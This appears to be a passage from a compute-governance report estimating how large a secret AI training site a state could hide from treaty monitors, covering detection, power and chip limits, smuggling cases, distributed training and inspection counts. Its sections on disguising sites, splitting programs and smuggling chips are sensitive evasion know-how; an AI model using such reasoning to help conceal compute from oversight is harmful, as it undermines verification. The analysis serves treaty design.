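The first worked estimate is of how large a site in a country like China could be and still have an even chance of staying hidden for two years from groundbreaking, long enough for a year of construction and a year of training. The government of such a country controls the electricity meters, has many large factories to use as hosts, and can disguise a site's purpose.

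| Limit | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50 MW | 150 MW | 300 MW |
| Electricity | 100 MW | 200 MW | 300 MW |
| Chips | 42 MW | 210 MW | 420 MW |
| Lowest of the three | 42 MW | 150 MW | 300 MW |

The low detection figure assumes that the disguise fails, leaving the site about as visible as an undisguised one in a first nationwide satellite search. The high figure is close to the load of the Soviet enrichment plant at Tomsk-7, which faced much weaker surveillance. The central figure is a judgment between the two and assumes that monitors see the building and accept its false purpose about half the time. The electricity figures are the earlier estimate of 200 MW and its range.

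The chip figures assume that the state diverts 1%, 5% or 10% of China's stock of 2.8 million H100e. In current numbers, this range is roughly equivalent to the AI Futures Project's 0.1–1.4% of world compute. A mix of old and new chips might need 1.5 kW of facility power per H100e, so 5% of the stock, or 140,000 H100e, would draw 210 MW.

The central estimate is therefore 150 MW, in the middle of the 110 to 190 MW that 100,000 H100e would need. With current chips, a site of that size could do about 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP in four months, slightly more than Grok 4's training took.

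The detection limit affects the result most. With the other two limits at their central values, changing the detection limit from its low to its high value raises the result from 50 to 200 MW. The same change in the chip limit raises it from 42 to 150 MW, and in the electricity limit only from 100 to 150 MW. Research on how well monitors can recognize data centers disguised as industrial sites would therefore improve the estimate more than better data on China's grid.

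The chip limit matters more than this comparison suggests, because ChinaTalk says its total is accurate only to within an order of magnitude, partly because China uses some compute remotely. If the true stock of chips is a third as large, diverting 5% of it would support only 70 MW, and the binding limit would be chip supply rather than detection.

The high result of 300 MW requires both the detection limit and the electricity limit to be high. If each had a 10% chance of being that high and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. But a very good host would raise both limits, so the chance could be close to 10%. The range of 40 to 300 MW probably has about an 80% chance of containing the true figure. That probability is also a judgment, and no published search has tested it.

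### A small state that imports its chips

The second estimate is for a country with no chip industry, an average electricity load of about 5,000 MW and a few large factories. As before, the government controls the meters and the target is an even chance over two years.

| Limit | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 MW | 30 MW | 100 MW |
| Electricity | 30 MW | 60 MW | 200 MW |
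| Chips | 5 MW | 23 MW | 116 MW |
| Lowest of the three | 5 MW | 23 MW | 100 MW |

The detection figures are lower than those for the large state because monitors can examine every big building in a small country and a new industrial complex would stand out. The electricity figures assume that the largest suitable host draws 90, 180 or 600 MW and can mask a load a third as large as its own. A few small states have one giant smelter and are at the high end.

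The chips would have to be smuggled, and news reports and a prosecution give some evidence of how large that trade can be. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July. American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported.

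An H100 costs about $25,000, or $41,000 with its share of the server. At $41,000 each, $2.5 billion buys 61,000 H100s, which need 116 MW. The low figure assumes that the state spends $100 million, and the central figure assumes $500 million. These smuggling cases all involve China, where a large domestic market can absorb the chips and many buyers share the risk. A small country with no AI industry would attract attention much sooner, and tracking under an agreement would be stricter than today's export controls, so the high figure of 116 MW is generous.

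The central result, rounded, is 25 MW. The chip supply affects it most. Varying that input across its range gives results from 5 to 30 MW, while varying detection gives 10 to 23 MW and varying the electricity limit changes nothing. Monitors of a state like this therefore gain more from watching chip sales than from studying its power grid. Even so, 23 MW of H100s could do about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in four months, which would exceed two of the four ceilings that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

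### From an even chance to other levels of confidence

An even chance is convenient for an estimate, but a negotiator may want the size that monitors would almost certainly find. Getting from one to the other requires an assumption about how the risk of discovery grows with the site. A simple form is

chance of staying hidden for two years = 0.5^((power ÷ 150 MW)^n)

With n = 1, the risk is proportional to the site's power. With n = 2, doubling the power quadruples the risk. The table uses both values of n for the large state. Its last column gives the ratio of gain to penalty above which cheating would be worth that risk.

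| Chance of staying hidden | Size if n = 1 | Size if n = 2 | Cheating pays if gain ÷ penalty exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11 MW | 41 MW | 0.05 |
| 75% | 62 MW | 97 MW | 0.33 |
| 50% | 150 MW | 150 MW | 1 |
| 25% | 300 MW | 210 MW | 3 |
| 5% | 650 MW | 310 MW | 19 |

The n = 2 column is probably closer to the truth, because almost no hosts could mask more than 300 MW. The same evidence therefore supports a limit of about 40 MW if the reader wants the size that almost always escapes detection, or about 310 MW if the reader wants the size that almost never does. Two analysts whose limits differ by a factor of eight may simply be using different confidence levels.

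The last column helps readers choose between the rows. If a state would lose three times as much from discovery as it could gain from the site, monitors only have to worry about sites smaller than 60 to 100 MW, because the risk of discovery outweighs the gain for anything larger. But a larger site can train a better model, so the gain rises with size too, and a state that would not risk discovery for a 50 MW site might risk it for a 200 MW one.

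A usable statement of the limit therefore needs several parts. For the large state, it could read: "A single disguised site with a facility power of 150 MW has about a 50% chance of staying hidden for two years from groundbreaking, given the monitoring and hardware of late 2026."

### Can a state split the program instead?

One objection is that a limit on one site does not limit a secret program. A state that can hide 50 MW once can perhaps do it six times, and distributed training would let the sites train one model together. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and then the sites exchange compressed updates and average them. This needs thousands of times less bandwidth than the connections inside a normal data center.

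*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulator to test an extreme version. Each site has at most 16 H100e, which is below every proposed registration threshold, and a household-grade internet connection of 100 megabits per second. The training run can last up to two years.

| Training compute | Sites needed | Hardware cost | Equivalent compute in one well-planned run |
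|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The low ceilings clearly fail against this. At the top end, splitting is very wasteful because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging thousands of them loses much of the work. Small sites also have little memory, so the model has to be small and gets far more training than it can use well. The last run in the table would need about 120 MW in total at Parshall's 26 kW per site. By the measure in the last column, it would achieve less than a single 10 MW site with current chips could in four months. Rahman notes that this measure penalizes moderate overtraining too heavily, because developers often choose to overtrain a model moderately to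 make it cheaper to run.

The results above 10^25 FLOP are very uncertain. Using a modified version of the same simulator, with ten times the bandwidth and a milder penalty for drifting copies, Parshall estimates that a 10^26 FLOP run would need 298 sites instead of 4,706. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than 10^26 FLOP.

Parshall also calculates how many random inspections would expose such a network. If k of N possible hosts contain a hidden site, the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is roughly

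visits = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

Fewer visits are needed when there are more hidden sites. The United States has about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip site but fewer than 700 for a 2,048-chip site. The table gives Parshall's counts for an agreement that allows two years for discovery, assuming memory doesn't limit the model.

| Training compute | 16-chip sites: number, visits a year | 128-chip sites: number, visits a year | 2,048-chip sites: number, visits a year |
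|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13, 24,112 | 2, 8,239 | 1, 329 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131, 2,649 | 18, 1,627 | 1, 329 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313, 267 | 174, 181 | 12, 77 |

The network is easiest to catch when it is most dangerous, because a run of 10^27 FLOP needs so many sites that a few hundred visits will probably include one. These counts assume that inspectors recognize every hidden site they visit and that electricity data have already ruled out all the smaller hosts. When Parshall adds back the hosts that a crude monthly screen would miss, the counts roughly double. If small sites can hide in much larger hosts, catching a 10^26 run takes up to about 7,400 visits a year, which is still practical for a government policing its own companies.

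People could also expose a scattered network. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need a technician's visit about once a year, and electricians and building staff may notice unusual equipment. If five people at each of 131 sites know about the network, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of talking (the invented figure used earlier), the secret has a 27% chance of lasting two years.

None of this is easy to apply to a state that hides its own program, because the state controls the meters and can keep inspectors out. Finding one small site may also prove little. Rahman doubts that a regulator could always show that the site belongs to a larger network.

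A state would also split its program differently, into a handful of sites of tens of megawatts with good fiber links, which would avoid most of the losses in Rahman's extreme case. By the formula for the large state, if n = 2, one 300 MW site has a 6% chance of staying hidden for two years, while six independent 50 MW sites have a 63% chance of all staying hidden that long. If n = 1, the chance is 25% either way. The objection is therefore correct if the risk of discovery rises steeply with size, as it probably does.

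The chip limit still applies to the whole program, however many buildings the chips are in. In the central case for the large state, splitting raises the total from 150 MW to at most 210 MW, because the chips then run out. Splitting adds nothing for the small state, because chips are already the limit there. This is why Rahman considers chip tracking especially effective against distributed training, which needs more hardware for the same result. One proposal would have each chip reply to signals from servers at known locations, so that the delay in its reply puts an upper limit on its distance from each server.

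A memory cap helps against the smallest sites. In Parshall's results, limiting each 16-chip site to the draft treaty's 1,280 gigabytes raises the number of sites needed for 10^27 FLOP from 1,313 to 33,838.

The single-site limit may become less useful as distributed training improves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade, but says nobody knows whether low-communication training can keep up with the frontier. If detection does become harder, agreements that rely on finding large buildings would depend almost entirely on their accounting for chips.

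### Common errors

The 10 MW figure for satellites rests on a single test and is not a proven floor. The test supports neither the claim that a state can hide 9 MW nor the claim that it cannot hide 11 MW.

Comparing a hidden site's facility power with a frontier site's IT power overstates the hidden site's relative size. A site with 150 MW of facility power appears to have 12% of Colossus 2's capacity when compared with Colossus 2's IT power of 1,246 MW. The correct share is 9%, because Colossus 2's facility power is about 1,620 MW.

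A higher limit in megawatts does not always mean a more dangerous site. A site with 100,000 H100e of computing power needs 190 MW if it uses H100s and 110 MW if it uses current chips, but it can train the same model either way. An analyst who converts a chip count to megawatts using figures for old hardware gets a larger and more alarming number, although the older site would be easier to find and no more capable.

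Cautious analysts sometimes add a safety margin at every step and lose track of the total. The central estimate for the large state, with a four-month run in 16-bit arithmetic, is 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Using the high figure of 300 MW, a two-year run and 8-bit arithmetic raises it to 1.4 × 10^28, or 24 times as much. Each choice is defensible alone, but together they require a site at the top of the range to stay hidden during construction and then run without a break for two years. It is better to use central values throughout the calculation and add one margin at the end, where everyone can see its size.
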